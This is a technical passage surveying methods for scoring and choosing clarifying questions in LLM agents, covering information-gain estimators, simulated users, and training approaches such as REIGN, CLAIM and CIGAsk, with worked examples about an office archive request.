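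They also tested a less cooperative user. At each clarification turn, the simulated user had a 20% chance of giving a dismissive reply such as "Just go with your best guess." The agent's answer model didn't include this behaviour. With two Llama models, REVOIR still had the highest correctness when the conversation ended with the agent's first answer. When users could correct the agent, REVOIR was best with the larger model. With the smaller one, it came within 0.004 of a version that maximises information gain, while asking about half as many questions. They then raised the chance of a dismissive reply in steps to 90% for the smaller model. REVOIR and the information-gain version both held up better than agents that decide what to ask without scoring.

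Dismissive replies are a mild test, because the agent can easily recognise that they contain no information. A confident wrong answer would do more harm. The smaller model also gained little from asking questions, so even a user who ignored every question could not have lowered its correctness much. With a fully attentive user and no corrections, its correctness was 0.54 with REVOIR and 0.49 when it answered without asking anything.

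## Scoring questions with open-ended answers

The question "What are the reports for?" has no short list of possible answers. One worker may type "the auditors", another may type "just freeing up space", and a third may write two sentences about a board meeting.

Treating each distinct reply as a separate answer doesn't work, because people rarely word anything the same way twice. Suppose the agent has 20 equally weighted interpretations, simulates one reply under each and gets 20 different sentences. Each reply then seems to identify its interpretation, so the question scores log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, the maximum. An irrelevant question such as "How is your week going?" would get the same score. Subtracting the answer noise doesn't help. With five replies per interpretation, all worded differently, the answer entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the noise is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so the difference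 is still 4.32 bits.

### Turning the question into multiple choice

Choudhury and colleagues avoid the problem by asking only questions with fixed options. The archive agent could ask "Are the reports for an audit, for a review meeting, or are you clearing space?" Here are some invented probabilities for each choice:

| Interpretation | Weight | Audit | Review meeting | Clearing space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
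| Calendar, move | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Calendar, copy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Fiscal, move | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fiscal, copy | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The answer entropy is 1.57 bits and the average noise is 1.17 bits. Subtracting the noise gives the question a score of about 0.4 bits, less than half the score of "Move or copy?".

This assumes that the agent can guess what people would say. A worker who needs the reports for a tax return has to choose "audit" as the nearest option or reject all three. The number of options also limits the score, since three answers can't provide more than log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

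### Grouping replies by meaning

The agent can also leave the question open and group the simulated replies itself. It would put "The auditors want them" and "We're being audited in June" in one group, then score the groups as if they were the options in a multiple-choice question. Zhang and Choi's method for detecting ambiguity groups simulated answers this way, though it doesn't simulate them separately for each interpretation.

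The score depends on how finely the agent groups the replies. If it merges the audit and the review meeting into "someone needs to read them", the score falls from 0.4 bits to 0.24, because merging them discards information that helps distinguish the calendar interpretation from the fiscal one. If the grouping is too fine, nearly every reply gets its own group and the score rises back towards the maximum.

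Even with sensible groups, simulating too few replies makes the score too high. Small samples tend to miss some of the possible answers, so the estimated entropy is too low. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), which studies how a model's uncertainty about its final answer changes as it reasons, estimates entropy from 16 sampled answers and notes that the estimate is biased for any finite sample. A question's score is the answer entropy minus the noise. The agent estimates the answer entropy from all the replies together, but the noise from only the few replies simulated under one interpretation, so it underestimates the noise by more and the difference is too large.

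This effect can be large. Suppose the replies to a useless question fall into ten equally likely groups, whatever the worker means. If the agent simulates five replies for each of four interpretations, the question scores about 1 bit on average, as much as the best possible yes-or-no question. With 50 replies for each interpretation, the false gain shrinks to about 0.1 bits, but the agent then needs 200 replies to score one question.

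### Comparing how likely each reply is

An agent that can read the model's probabilities doesn't need groups. It simulates a reply under one interpretation, then checks how probable those exact words would have been under the others. With *N* equally weighted interpretations and one reply *y*ₙ for each, the estimate is

EIG ≈ (1/*N*) Σₙ log₂ [P(*y*ₙ | *n*) ÷ average of P(*y*ₙ | *m*) over all *m*]

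Suppose there are two interpretations, A and B, and one reply is simulated under each. The reply simulated under A has a probability of 0.02 under A and 0.005 under B, for an average of 0.0125. It is 1.6 times as probable under A as on average, which gives log₂ 1.6 = 0.68 bits. The reply simulated under B has a probability of 0.03 under B and 0.01 under A, so the ratio is 1.5 and the result is 0.58 bits. The question's score is the mean of the two results, 0.63 bits.

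This is a form of nested Monte Carlo, the general method behind the BED-LLM estimator. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) describes a version in which the experimenter draws fresh hypotheses for every simulated outcome. The error in that version shrinks only with the cube root of the total computation, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a thousand times as much computation, compared with a hundred times as much for ordinary sampling.

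Fresh hypotheses can also make the estimate too high. If the outcome is improbable under all of them, the agent treats it as surprising and therefore informative. In the example, comparing each reply only with the rival interpretation gives ratios of 4 and 3 and a score of 1.79 bits, although two equally likely interpretations contain only 1 bit of uncertainty. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, include the hypothesis that produced the outcome in the average, as the formula above does. They prove that the estimate is then never too high on average.

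Including the reply's own interpretation in the average also limits the score to log₂ *N*. The average is at least 1/*N* of the reply's probability under that interpretation, so the ratio can't exceed *N*. This limit is harmless if the list is complete, because *N* equally likely interpretations contain exactly log₂ *N* bits of uncertainty, but it matters when the list is a sample from a larger set. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) advises caution when the true information is high or the sample is small. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely meanings, a question that narrows them to ten is worth 6.64 bits and one that identifies the meaning is worth 9.97. With a sample of 20, both would score a little over 4 bits, and the agent could hardly tell them apart.

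A more practical problem is that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its wording. Some wording effects cancel out. For example, a typo that makes a reply a hundred times less probable under every interpretation leaves the ratios unchanged. But the interpretation is included in the answer model's prompt, so it affects the wording of the reply as well as the content. Suppose that, through style alone, the prompt makes each word of a 20-word reply 10% more probable under its own interpretation. The whole reply is then 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 times as probable, and with two interpretations the question gains 0.80 bits, even if the reply contains nothing relevant. Longer replies push the score of every open question closer to the ceiling, which brings back the original problem.

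### Reweighting the interpretations after each reply

The agent can assess what a reply implies instead of how probable it was. It simulates a reply, updates the weights as it would after a real one, and measures the remaining entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues do this in REIGN, a version of their method that maximises information gain. They simulate one reply for each interpretation and turn the model's 0-to-10 ratings into new weights.

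Suppose a simulated worker who wants the fiscal quarter's reports copied answers "The auditors asked for them", and the model rates the four interpretations 4, 6, 7 and 9, in the order of the table. If the agent divides each rating by the total, the weights range from 0.15 to 0.35, and the entropy falls from 2 bits (for equal weights) to 1.94, a gain of 0.06 bits. If the agent takes exponentials of the ratings before dividing, the entropy falls to 0.80, a gain of 1.20 bits.

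The size of the gain matters because REIGN weighs it against the user's effort. It divides entropy by its maximum, so if the maximum is 2 bits, a gain of 0.06 bits counts as about 0.03. With a budget of 50 words for the user's message, a 52-word reply incurs a penalty of 0.04, which is enough to cancel that gain.

Reweighting is easier if the agent is only trying to settle something simple, such as which quarter the worker means. The agent can then simulate replies and read the model's probability of "fiscal" after each one, so the model never has to judge the probability of a sentence. Choudhury and colleagues give the estimator for this answer-first approach, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the separate entropies. If four replies imply probabilities of 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.3, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. The separate entropies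 average 0.60 bits, so the question is expected to reduce uncertainty by about 0.29 bits.

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) measures information gain from free-form replies without a list of interpretations. One model questions another to identify a household object, and an "interpreter" model converts each reply into rated properties. For example, if the reply is "It's shiny and metallic", the interpreter might rate "metal" 0.9, "steel" 0.7 and "aluminum" 0.6. These ratings update a distribution over properties, and the information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one.

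According to the printed formulas, this measure mostly rewards replies that mention new properties. If those three properties haven't come up before, they take 86% of the total weight, and the reply scores more than 30 bits because the formula treats their previous weight as one in a trillion. A reply that only strengthens familiar properties can't score more than about 1.4 bits. The measure still predicts game length. Hutson and colleagues found that an increase of one standard deviation went with games 43% shorter. This may be because a player who keeps asking nearly the same question doesn't learn of any new properties.

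Their other measure uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts such as "a knife is sharp". It matches the reply to properties in the database, keeps every object that has at least one of them, and counts how much the list shrinks. A more detailed reply can therefore score lower, since "sharp and made of metal" keeps all the sharp things and all the metal things. Requiring every property would fix this, but the right object would drop out whenever the database lacked one of those facts about it. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with games only 19% shorter. Both measures score a reply after it arrives, so an agent would have to average over simulated replies to choose a question with them.

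### Checking the guess against the right interpretation

Entropy measures how confident the agent is, whether or not it is right. Suppose the simulated worker wants the fiscal quarter's reports copied, but after the reply the model puts 97% of the weight on "calendar, move" and 1% on each of the others. Entropy falls from 1.85 bits to 0.24, so the reweighting method records a gain of 1.6 bits even though the agent misunderstood the reply.

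The agent can catch this, because it knows which interpretation it used to simulate the reply. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* includes a suitable formula:

EIG ≥ H(weights now) + average of log₂(new weight of the interpretation behind the reply)

In the misunderstood case, that weight is 0.01 and its logarithm is −6.64, so the reply contributes −4.8 bits instead of +1.6. If the model's weights for the right interpretation were 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 after the four simulated replies, the formula would give 1.85 − 1.03 = 0.81 bits. With enough replies, the result is a lower bound on the information gain however badly the model guesses, and it is exact if the model updates by Bayes' rule. The formula doesn't require the probability of any reply, so it works with models that return only text.

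Foster and colleagues similarly prove that their estimate, which compares likelihoods, remains a lower bound if any non-negative score of how well an outcome fits a hypothesis replaces the likelihood. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' ratings could therefore serve as the scores. For a complete list with equal weights, the bound is calculated by dividing the scores by their total and applying the formula above. In the auditor example, the right interpretation has a rating of 9 out of a total of 26, so the reply contributes 2 + log₂(9/26) = 0.47 bits. REIGN already calculates these normalized scores but uses their entropy instead. Switching to the bound would take no extra model calls, and it seems to me the most promising option here for an agent with a short list of interpretations.

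Researchers in experimental design often train a neural network to estimate these scores. *Bayesian Experimental Design for Implicit Models by Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (2020) does this for simulators that can generate outcomes but can't compute their probabilities. Training a network for each request would take far too long in a conversation, but a prompted language model can estimate the scores without further training.

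*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies nearly the same idea to language models. It scores an exchange by how much the question and reply raise the log-probability of the user's true goal, divided by the length of the goal. Computing the score requires knowing the goal, so it serves as a training signal and can't score questions for a real user. A simulated user who is too helpful can also distort the score by revealing the goal in reply to a generic question, which then scores highly. The researchers therefore use a strict simulated user, who gives information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

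Every method that simulates free-form replies has this weakness. It also affects the lower bounds, which are valid only for users who reply as the simulated ones do. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user gives short but informative replies, which probably makes open questions look better than they are.

### Comparing final answers before and after a reply

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) scores questions without using interpretations of the request. Five different language models respond to the request, and the method groups their responses by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. One of the five then writes a clarifying question and a simulated reply. All five models respond again, given this exchange, and the question's score is the amount by which the entropy falls.

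Suppose three of the five models would move the calendar quarter's reports, one would copy them and one would move the fiscal quarter's. The entropy of these answers is 1.37 bits. If the simulated reply to "Move or copy?" is "copy", four models might then copy the calendar quarter's reports and one the fiscal quarter's. This lowers the entropy to 0.72 bits, so the question scores the difference, 0.65. With three candidate questions, the procedure takes up to 25 model calls. Yang and colleagues use it only to build training data for a single model, so users don't have to wait for it.

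Yang and colleagues call the result information gain, but it is the gain from a single simulated reply, not the expected gain. In a guessing game with 20 equally likely animals, "Is it a pangolin?" yields 0.29 bits on average, but it scores 4.32 bits if the simulated reply is "yes". Simulating a reply for each interpretation and averaging the scores would give the expected gain, but the method has no list of interpretations.

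The score can also be negative. If all five models would move the calendar quarter's reports, the entropy starts at zero. After a reply of "fiscal", they may move different reports because they use different start dates for the fiscal year, and the entropy rises. The question then scores worse than one that changes nothing, even though it exposed a mistake all five would have made. *From Answers to Interpretations* proves that an estimate based on responses can be zero even when several interpretations remain possible.

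Using different models makes this kind of false agreement less common. Yang and colleagues tested this on IN3, a set of task instructions, 88% of which need clarification. Repeated samples from one model marked 34% of the instructions as needing it, while five different models marked 73%. But on another benchmark, where half the requests need clarification, the five models marked 61%, so some of their disagreement doesn't come from ambiguity.

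Five responses are also too few to measure a wide spread. "Give me some gift ideas" might have 100 equally likely answers, and a good question might narrow them to ten, a gain of 3.32 bits. But five responses drawn from ten ideas are still mostly different, so the measured gain would average only about 0.34 bits. Chance also affects the score. If each model has a 20% chance of giving an unusual response, all five agree 33% of the time and exactly one differs 41% of the time, and the score differs by 0.72 bits between these two cases.

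Even so, the score seems to contain useful information. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on questions chosen without it, the share of the model's questions that were about the right missing detail fell from 55% to 43% on one benchmark and by more on two others.

### Open or closed questions

An open question can provide more information per turn because it allows more answers. In Hutson and colleagues' game, players had up to 50 turns to identify each of 858 objects. Left to themselves, the models rarely asked open questions, which made up only 5.9% of the total for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers then required every question to be open, except for direct guesses at the object:

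| Model | Objects found, no restriction | Objects found, open questions only | Average questions when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.4% | 97.4% | 23.3 → 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 98.5% | 20.1 → 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74.1% | 87.3% | 16.5 → 13.4 |

Part of the improvement may come from asking less repetitive questions. The models tended to ask several similar questions in a row, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two consecutive questions of the same type raised Llama's success rate to 80.0%, even though it could still ask yes-or-no questions.

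The game also suits open questions better than most requests do. The answerer knows the object and describes it cooperatively, and the rules forbid asking "What is the object?" For the archive request, the equivalent question is "What exactly do you mean?" A simulated worker with an interpretation in the prompt would state it, so the question would score the full 1.85 bits. A real worker who hasn't noticed the ambiguity might only repeat "last quarter's reports."

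Open questions also usually take the user more effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' word budget doesn't reflect this for short replies, since a 50-word limit penalizes neither a one-word reply nor a 40-word one. Suppose instead that every word the worker reads or types subtracts 0.02 bits from the question's score. "What are the reports for?" with a 12-word reply would lose 0.34 of the 0.4 bits it provides, while "Move or copy?" with a one-word reply would lose 0.08 of its 0.97.

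Closed questions lose this advantage when there are too many possible answers to list. If the archive could go in any of 500 equally likely folders, "Which folder?" provides 8.97 bits in one reply, while yes-or-no questions would need about nine turns. The folder question is also easy to score, because each folder has one name and the agent can count distinct replies. Questions about purposes and preferences are harder to score because users can word the same reply in many ways. Their replies may also reveal a meaning that the agent never listed, and a score calculated from the list doesn't include that benefit.

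## Where the candidate questions come from

Scoring can rank candidate questions but can't improve them. If all five candidates for the archive request ask which quarter the worker means, the agent will ask about the quarter, even though "Move or copy?" would be more useful. Suppose each question a model writes has a one-in-five chance of being good. Five independent attempts include at least one good question 67% of the time, and 15 attempts do so 96% of the time. But a model's attempts are rarely independent, since the same prompt tends to produce the same idea in different words.

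### Proposing from the conversation or from the list

The simplest approach is to show the model the conversation so far and ask for several questions. Choudhury and colleagues compare this with a second prompt, in which they also give the model the current list of interpretations and ask for questions that split the list into roughly balanced groups. With both prompts, they request all the questions at once, at a fairly high temperature, so that the questions differ from one another.

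If a model is given the four archive interpretations, it will almost certainly notice that they differ in which quarter they refer to and in what happens to the originals. Otherwise, it may ask about something on which all four agree, such as the file format, and that question scores zero.

Choudhury and colleagues found that showing the list of interpretations worked well in guessing games but less well for film preferences, where the interpretations are complex and overlap. This makes sense because "Does it have feathers?" cleanly divides a list of animals, but there is no such clean split among profiles that all mention historical dramas with varying enthusiasm.

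They also warn that the questions can fit the list too closely. In an extreme case, the model could name half the people on its list and ask whether the hidden person is one of them. That question scores a full bit on the list, but the answer is "no" for everyone the model failed to list. "Is this person European?" may split the list just as evenly, and it also splits the people who aren't on it.

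### Taking questions from a fixed structure

The structure of the task can also supply the questions. If an agent represents the request as a tool's parameters, as Suri and colleagues' agent does, each missing parameter suggests one question. For an archive tool with two missing parameters, the agent might ask "Which quarter?" and "Move or copy?", and the answers would give it all it needs. But it would never ask "What are the reports for?", because no parameter records the purpose, even though the answer might settle both parameters.

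Where there is no tool definition, a designer can choose the aspects by hand. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this for searches in which the user supplies a picture and a change, such as "make it more formal". The pool covers four aspects: what stays the same, what may change without mattering, the viewpoint and the background. A model turns these into specific questions, such as whether the background should stay the same, and the system asks the one with the highest expected information gain. The paper also describes a small ranking model that learns to approximate this score and to correct consistent errors in the predicted answers. The results tables are labelled as placeholders, so the paper describes a design but doesn't provide evidence that it works.

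*Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and uses a fixed set of 32 questions, each with its own cost. The system divides each question's expected information gain by its cost. By that rule, "Calendar or fiscal?" would rank above "Move or copy?" if its cost were at least 10% lower. Once one hypothesis passes a confidence threshold, the system instead picks a question that separates the leading hypothesis from all the others, including very improbable ones. It reports an answer only if the leading hypothesis passes this check.

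With a fixed pool of questions, a designer can test the wording beforehand and measure how people answer. For example, they might find that workers misread "Move or copy?" far more often than "Should the originals stay where they are?" But the agent can't ask about anything the designer didn't foresee.

### Keeping the candidates different

A model that writes its own questions needs a way to avoid repeating itself. Yang and colleagues have it write three questions in sequence, each with a label for the aspect it covers. The prompt for each later question includes the earlier questions and labels, with an instruction not to reuse an aspect. The model makes up the labels as it goes, so this works for any request. But it could label one aspect "time period" and another "which quarter", and so ask the same thing twice.

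*CONTRA* (2026), a method for clarifying programming tasks, generates candidate questions in rounds. In each round, the model writes some questions after seeing the earlier candidates and others without seeing them. Seeing the earlier candidates presumably helps it look for gaps, while starting afresh keeps it from following the same line of thought. A review step merges duplicates, and the search ends when two rounds in a row add nothing new or a limit is reached. The number of candidates therefore depends on the request, which seems better than always asking for a fixed number, such as five, even when a request has only two ambiguities.

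### Why the best score is usually too high

More candidates raise the chance of including a good question, but they also make the winning score less reliable. Suppose five questions are each worth 0.5 bits, and the agent's estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the five averages 0.62 bits because the agent picks the question with the largest upward error. With 15 candidates the highest estimate averages 0.67 bits, and with 50 it averages 0.72.

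This often does little harm to the choice of question. With errors of that size, "Calendar or fiscal?" would score higher than "Move or copy?" about a quarter of the time, and the agent would lose only 0.09 bits. The harm is greater when the agent uses the score to decide whether to ask at all. If a question must be worth 0.6 bits to justify interrupting the worker, none of the five qualifies, yet the highest estimate passes the threshold 58% of the time. Scoring the top-scoring question again with fresh simulated answers removes this bias.

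Errors also matter more when some scores are noisier than others. With a single simulated reply, as in Yang and colleagues' method, a question that divides 20 animals evenly always scores 1 bit, but "Is it a pangolin?" scores 4.32 bits if the reply is "yes". Suppose the candidates are one question that divides the animals evenly and two that each name an animal, and the simulated player picks a new animal at random for each question. One of the two poor questions gets the highest score about 10% of the time. With 14 poor questions, this happens about half the time.

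Averaging over all the interpretations removes most of this error, and using answer probabilities instead of sampled replies, as BED-LLM does, reduces it further. But if the model wrote its questions to split a particular list, scoring them on the same list again makes them look better than they are. A designer could avoid this by having the model write questions from one half of the list and scoring them on the other half.

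### Training on pairs of good and bad questions

A developer can train a model to write high-scoring questions instead of scoring candidates in every conversation. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, point out that methods like BED-LLM multiply the computation needed for every turn without making the model better at asking questions.

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi made an early attempt in *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024). They had Llama 2-Chat 7B, a small and now very old model, play Twenty Questions with a known list of eight candidates. At each turn, the model wrote questions until one split the remaining candidates exactly in half, according to its own judgement of the answers. They paired that question with rejected ones that scored below 0.8 bits, producing 55,000 pairs. They then applied direct preference optimization, a training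 method that makes the better output of each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

| Test games | Targets found | Questions when successful | Average gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from the training categories | 57% → 69% | 7.1 → 5.2 | 0.34 → 0.45 |
| Everyday things from new categories | 51% → 61% | 7.5 → 5.2 | 0.29 → 0.40 |
| Celebrities | 71% → 72% | 7.6 → 5.1 | 0.35 → 0.47 |
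| 16 candidates instead of 8 | 44% → 51% | 9.5 → 6.3 | 0.31 → 0.38 |
| 29 varied candidates | 17% → 31% | 8.8 → 8.1 | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Training on the good questions alone raised the average gain in the first three rows but lowered the share of targets found, from 57% to 47% in the first row. The model seems to have needed the bad questions as examples of what to avoid. With eight candidates, a 2–6 split is already worth 0.81 bits, so a rejected question could at best separate one candidate from the other seven. Because the rejected questions were so poor, the model had little chance to learn the difference between a good question and a slightly better one.

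### Rewarding progress towards a known intent

Mazzaccara and colleagues could calculate the expected gain because they had a complete list of candidates. The training methods of 2026 mostly do without a list. In training, the developer knows what the simulated user wants, so it is enough to measure how much an exchange raises the model's belief in that one intent:

gain = log₂ P(true intent after the exchange) − log₂ P(true intent before it)

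In the archive example, a worker who wants the fiscal quarter's reports copied has a weight of 0.1. The answer "fiscal" raises it to 0.33, a gain of 1.74 bits. The answer "copy" raises it to 0.25, a gain of 1.32. For this worker, the question about the quarter is better, although "Move or copy?" has the higher expected gain. Here are the gains for all four intents:

| True intent | Weight | "Calendar or fiscal?" | "Move or copy?" |
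|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar, move | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Calendar, copy | 0.3 | 0.51 | 1.32 |
| Fiscal, move | 0.2 | 1.74 | 0.74 |
| Fiscal, copy | 0.1 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Weighted average | | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The weighted averages are the expected information gains calculated earlier. A single training conversation can reward the wrong question, but over many conversations the rewards average out to the expected gain if the simulated users have each intent as often as the model predicts and the model updates by Bayes' rule.

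When the model's beliefs are wrong, the two measures differ, and training has an advantage. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that "quarter" means the calendar quarter, but half the workers in the finance department mean the fiscal one. The agent would estimate a gain of 0.29 bits from asking. But asking a worker who means the fiscal quarter gains 4.32 bits, so the average reward in training would be 2.2 bits. Training therefore strongly rewards the model for asking about what it tends to get wrong, which a run-time score based on its own beliefs can't do.

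In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether this gain identifies good questions. At each turn of Twenty Questions, they sampled eight questions, simulated the answer to each for the real secret word, and asked the one that most increased the model's belief in that word. Success rose for all three model sizes they tried. An agent can't choose questions this way with a real user, because it would already need to know what the user means, but a developer can use the same gain as a training reward.

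They did so with two small Qwen3 models, adding the gain to a reward for winning the game. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, went from finding 13% of the secret words to 34%, compared with 24% for a standard method that rewarded only the outcome. Their reward counts a fall in belief as zero, which could cause trouble in other settings because an irrelevant question that randomly pushes the model's beliefs up and down would still get a positive reward on average.

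### Rewards for clarifying real tasks

Deng and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply this reward to customer-service agents that use tools. A separate small model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each tool call and either asks the user one question or stays silent. Their reward is the gain formula divided by the length of the written goal in tokens, and silence earns zero. By Bayes' rule, the undivided gain also equals

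log₂ [P(answer | true intent) ÷ P(answer)]

so an answer earns a high reward if it is much more probable from this user than from users in general. (This assumes that asking the question doesn't by itself change what the user wants.)

In one of their examples, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers. Asking her to confirm the colour and size gets a reward of −0.05, because she has already given them. Asking how she wants to pay gets 0.65, because she replies with a gift card number, a long string that the model could not have guessed. This suggests a weakness in the reward, since a missing detail counts for more if it takes many tokens to write. The reward may therefore favour questions about card numbers over a question like "Move or copy?", which has a one-word answer.

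Training is by reinforcement learning. The clarifier writes several questions at the same point in a conversation, a simulated user answers each, and questions that earn more than the group's average become more probable. Deng and colleagues trained a clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters on retail conversations, then attached it to five different agents and tested it on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks:

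| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Average | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 23.6% | 24.6 |
| Untrained, 8 billion parameters | 21.9% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 25.6 |
| Trained, 1.7 billion parameters | 24.2% | 29.9% | 27.3% | 24.9 |

The trained clarifier raised the average success rate by 3.7 percentage points and added only 0.3 steps. The improvement is small, since a 5.4-point gain on 50 airline tasks is fewer than three extra tasks per agent. But all five agents improved in both domains, even though the clarifier was not trained on any airline tasks. There was also limited room to improve. One agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when the user explained everything at the start, and it reached 17.8% with the trained clarifier.

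When Deng and colleagues replaced the gain with a language model's rating of each question's quality, the same agent's average success fell to 13.2%, below the 15.4% it reached without any clarifier. It fell to 12.8% when they rewarded the final belief in the goal without subtracting the initial belief. The second result is puzzling because the subtraction lowers the reward equally for every question asked at the same point, so it can't change their order. The difference may come from how the two rewards score staying silent, or from chance in training.

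Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a single model both to ask questions and to answer the request. Their main test uses questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, rewards a question by comparing two versions of the conversation:

gain = log P(right answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(right answer | same conversation without the reply)

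Both versions contain the question, so credit can come only from the reply. In Deng and colleagues' formula, the earlier version lacks both the question and the reply, so a clarifier might get credit just for including a good guess in its question, such as "Do you want gray leather sneakers in size 10?"

CIGAsk calculates both probabilities with a copy of the model that is frozen during training. When the researchers instead used the model being trained, as Deng and colleagues do, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 on a scale from 0 to 1. The CIGAsk researchers attribute this drop to the reward shifting as the model changes.

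The gain can't teach a model to start asking, because a conversation without questions has no gain to measure. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus of 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and a penalty of 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Not asking about a clear request earns zero. Removing either part made the answers worse:

| Rewards besides answer accuracy | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear |
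|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Gain only | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |

These results come from single training runs, so small differences may be chance. The best version still asks too many questions. It asks about 26% of the clear requests, and because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its questions are unnecessary. The same recipe applied to another model, Gemma 2 9B, did much better on this point, asking about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones, with an answer score of 0.774.

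### Learning from questions chosen in advance

CLAIM, Yang and colleagues' method, uses information gain earlier, to choose the training examples. For each of about 10,000 requests, a pipeline of several models decides whether clarification is necessary. If it is, the pipeline keeps the best-scoring of three candidate questions. Llama 3.1 8B then learns to reproduce the decision, the aspect to ask about and the question. A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards matching the pipeline's decision and producing plausible, well-formed output, but does not reward information gain.

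This is how often each version's questions were about the right missing detail, according to a language model that compared them with reference answers:

| Version | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| Trained on questions chosen without the gain | 43% | 51% | 45% |
| Trained on questions chosen by the gain | 55% | 72% | 62% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 57% | 63% | 64% |
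| The pipeline itself, with no training | 52% | 68% | 58% |

The gain helped even though scores based on one reply are noisy, probably because training on thousands of examples averages out much of the noise. If an agent used such a score with a real user, each error would affect the conversation directly. Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of decisions about whether to ask by about 2 to 3 percentage points on every benchmark, but it made the questions worse on IN3.

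Li, Chang and Garcia use a more exact teacher, a program that tracks its beliefs mathematically and always asks the question with the highest expected gain. Llama 3.1 8B learned to imitate it in three tasks. In a game with 40 possible secret words, the model's average number of attempts fell from 32 to 3.4, compared with 2.3 for the teacher. Models did worse when they learned from a teacher that had the same beliefs but asked random questions, or from a language model with 70 billion parameters. Having the model write out its current beliefs before each question also helped in two of the tasks. But this kind of teacher requires a task with a precise set of possibilities and known rules for the answers, which an office request doesn't have.

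### What training saves and what it requires

CLAIM's trained model replaces the pipeline's many calls with one. Producing its 10,000 training examples took about 57 million tokens, roughly as many as running the pipeline for 10,000 users. Leaving aside the computation used for training, the model therefore starts to save tokens after about 10,000 requests. Training can also be modest, as CIGAsk's larger model took 22 hours on eight H100 processors.

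But the developer needs information that ordinary conversations rarely contain. Deng and colleagues' reward requires a written statement of the user's true goal. CIGAsk requires the right answer and a label marking each request as ambiguous or clear. CLAIM has neither requirement, but it treats disagreement between models as a sign of what users have left unsaid.

All three also depend on simulated users. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o in that role with a 3-billion-parameter model, CIGAsk's answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Only one of the eight replies they checked from the small model matched what the user was supposed to want, so the clarifier had often asked a sensible question and received a misleading reply. With a 7-billion-parameter model, all eight replies were correct and the score was almost as high as with GPT-4o. Deng and colleagues adopted their strict simulated user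 after a clarifier trained with a more cooperative one learned to keep asking whether there was anything else to add.

A trained model is also harder to adjust. If a finance department's workers mean the fiscal quarter half the time, the developer of an agent with explicit weights can change one number. A trained clarifier's expectations are built in, so the developer has to retrain it or hope that an instruction in the prompt is enough. Evidence on how well the skill carries over to new tasks is mixed. Deng and colleagues' clarifier carried over from retail to airlines, but Li, Chang and Garcia found little transfer when they left one of their three tasks out of training.

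Choudhury and colleagues prefer scoring at run time because it works with any existing model and needs no examples from the task, but they regard better-trained models as complementary. A trained model could write the candidates, and the agent could score a handful of them when a mistake would have serious consequences. Scoring would help little if training had narrowed the model's output to a few questions. Auzina and colleagues found some evidence against such narrowing in Twenty Questions, where their trained models solved more games than the untrained ones even when each had up to 128 attempts at the same game.

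## Planning several questions ahead

Suppose a user with two accounts, A and B, tells an agent to "pay this invoice from my account." The agent considers the user equally likely to mean either one. It also considers each account equally likely to be the user's default, and gives a 50% chance that the user means the default.

Suppose an agent needs to know whether a user means account A or account B. "Which is your default account?" scores zero bits, because a user who means A is just as likely to have B as the default. "Do you mean the default one?" also scores zero, because users say "yes" half the time whichever account they mean. Together, though, the two answers identify the account. For example, if the default is A and the user doesn't mean the default, the user means B. Scoring questions one at a time would therefore give the agent no reason to ask either.

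The agent could ask "A or B?", but the user may not know the accounts by the names the bank's system uses. Changing the probabilities can also make the exact zeros positive. If 70% of users mean their default account, learning which account is the default provides 0.12 bits, and a one-step agent would start with that question if no other question scored higher.

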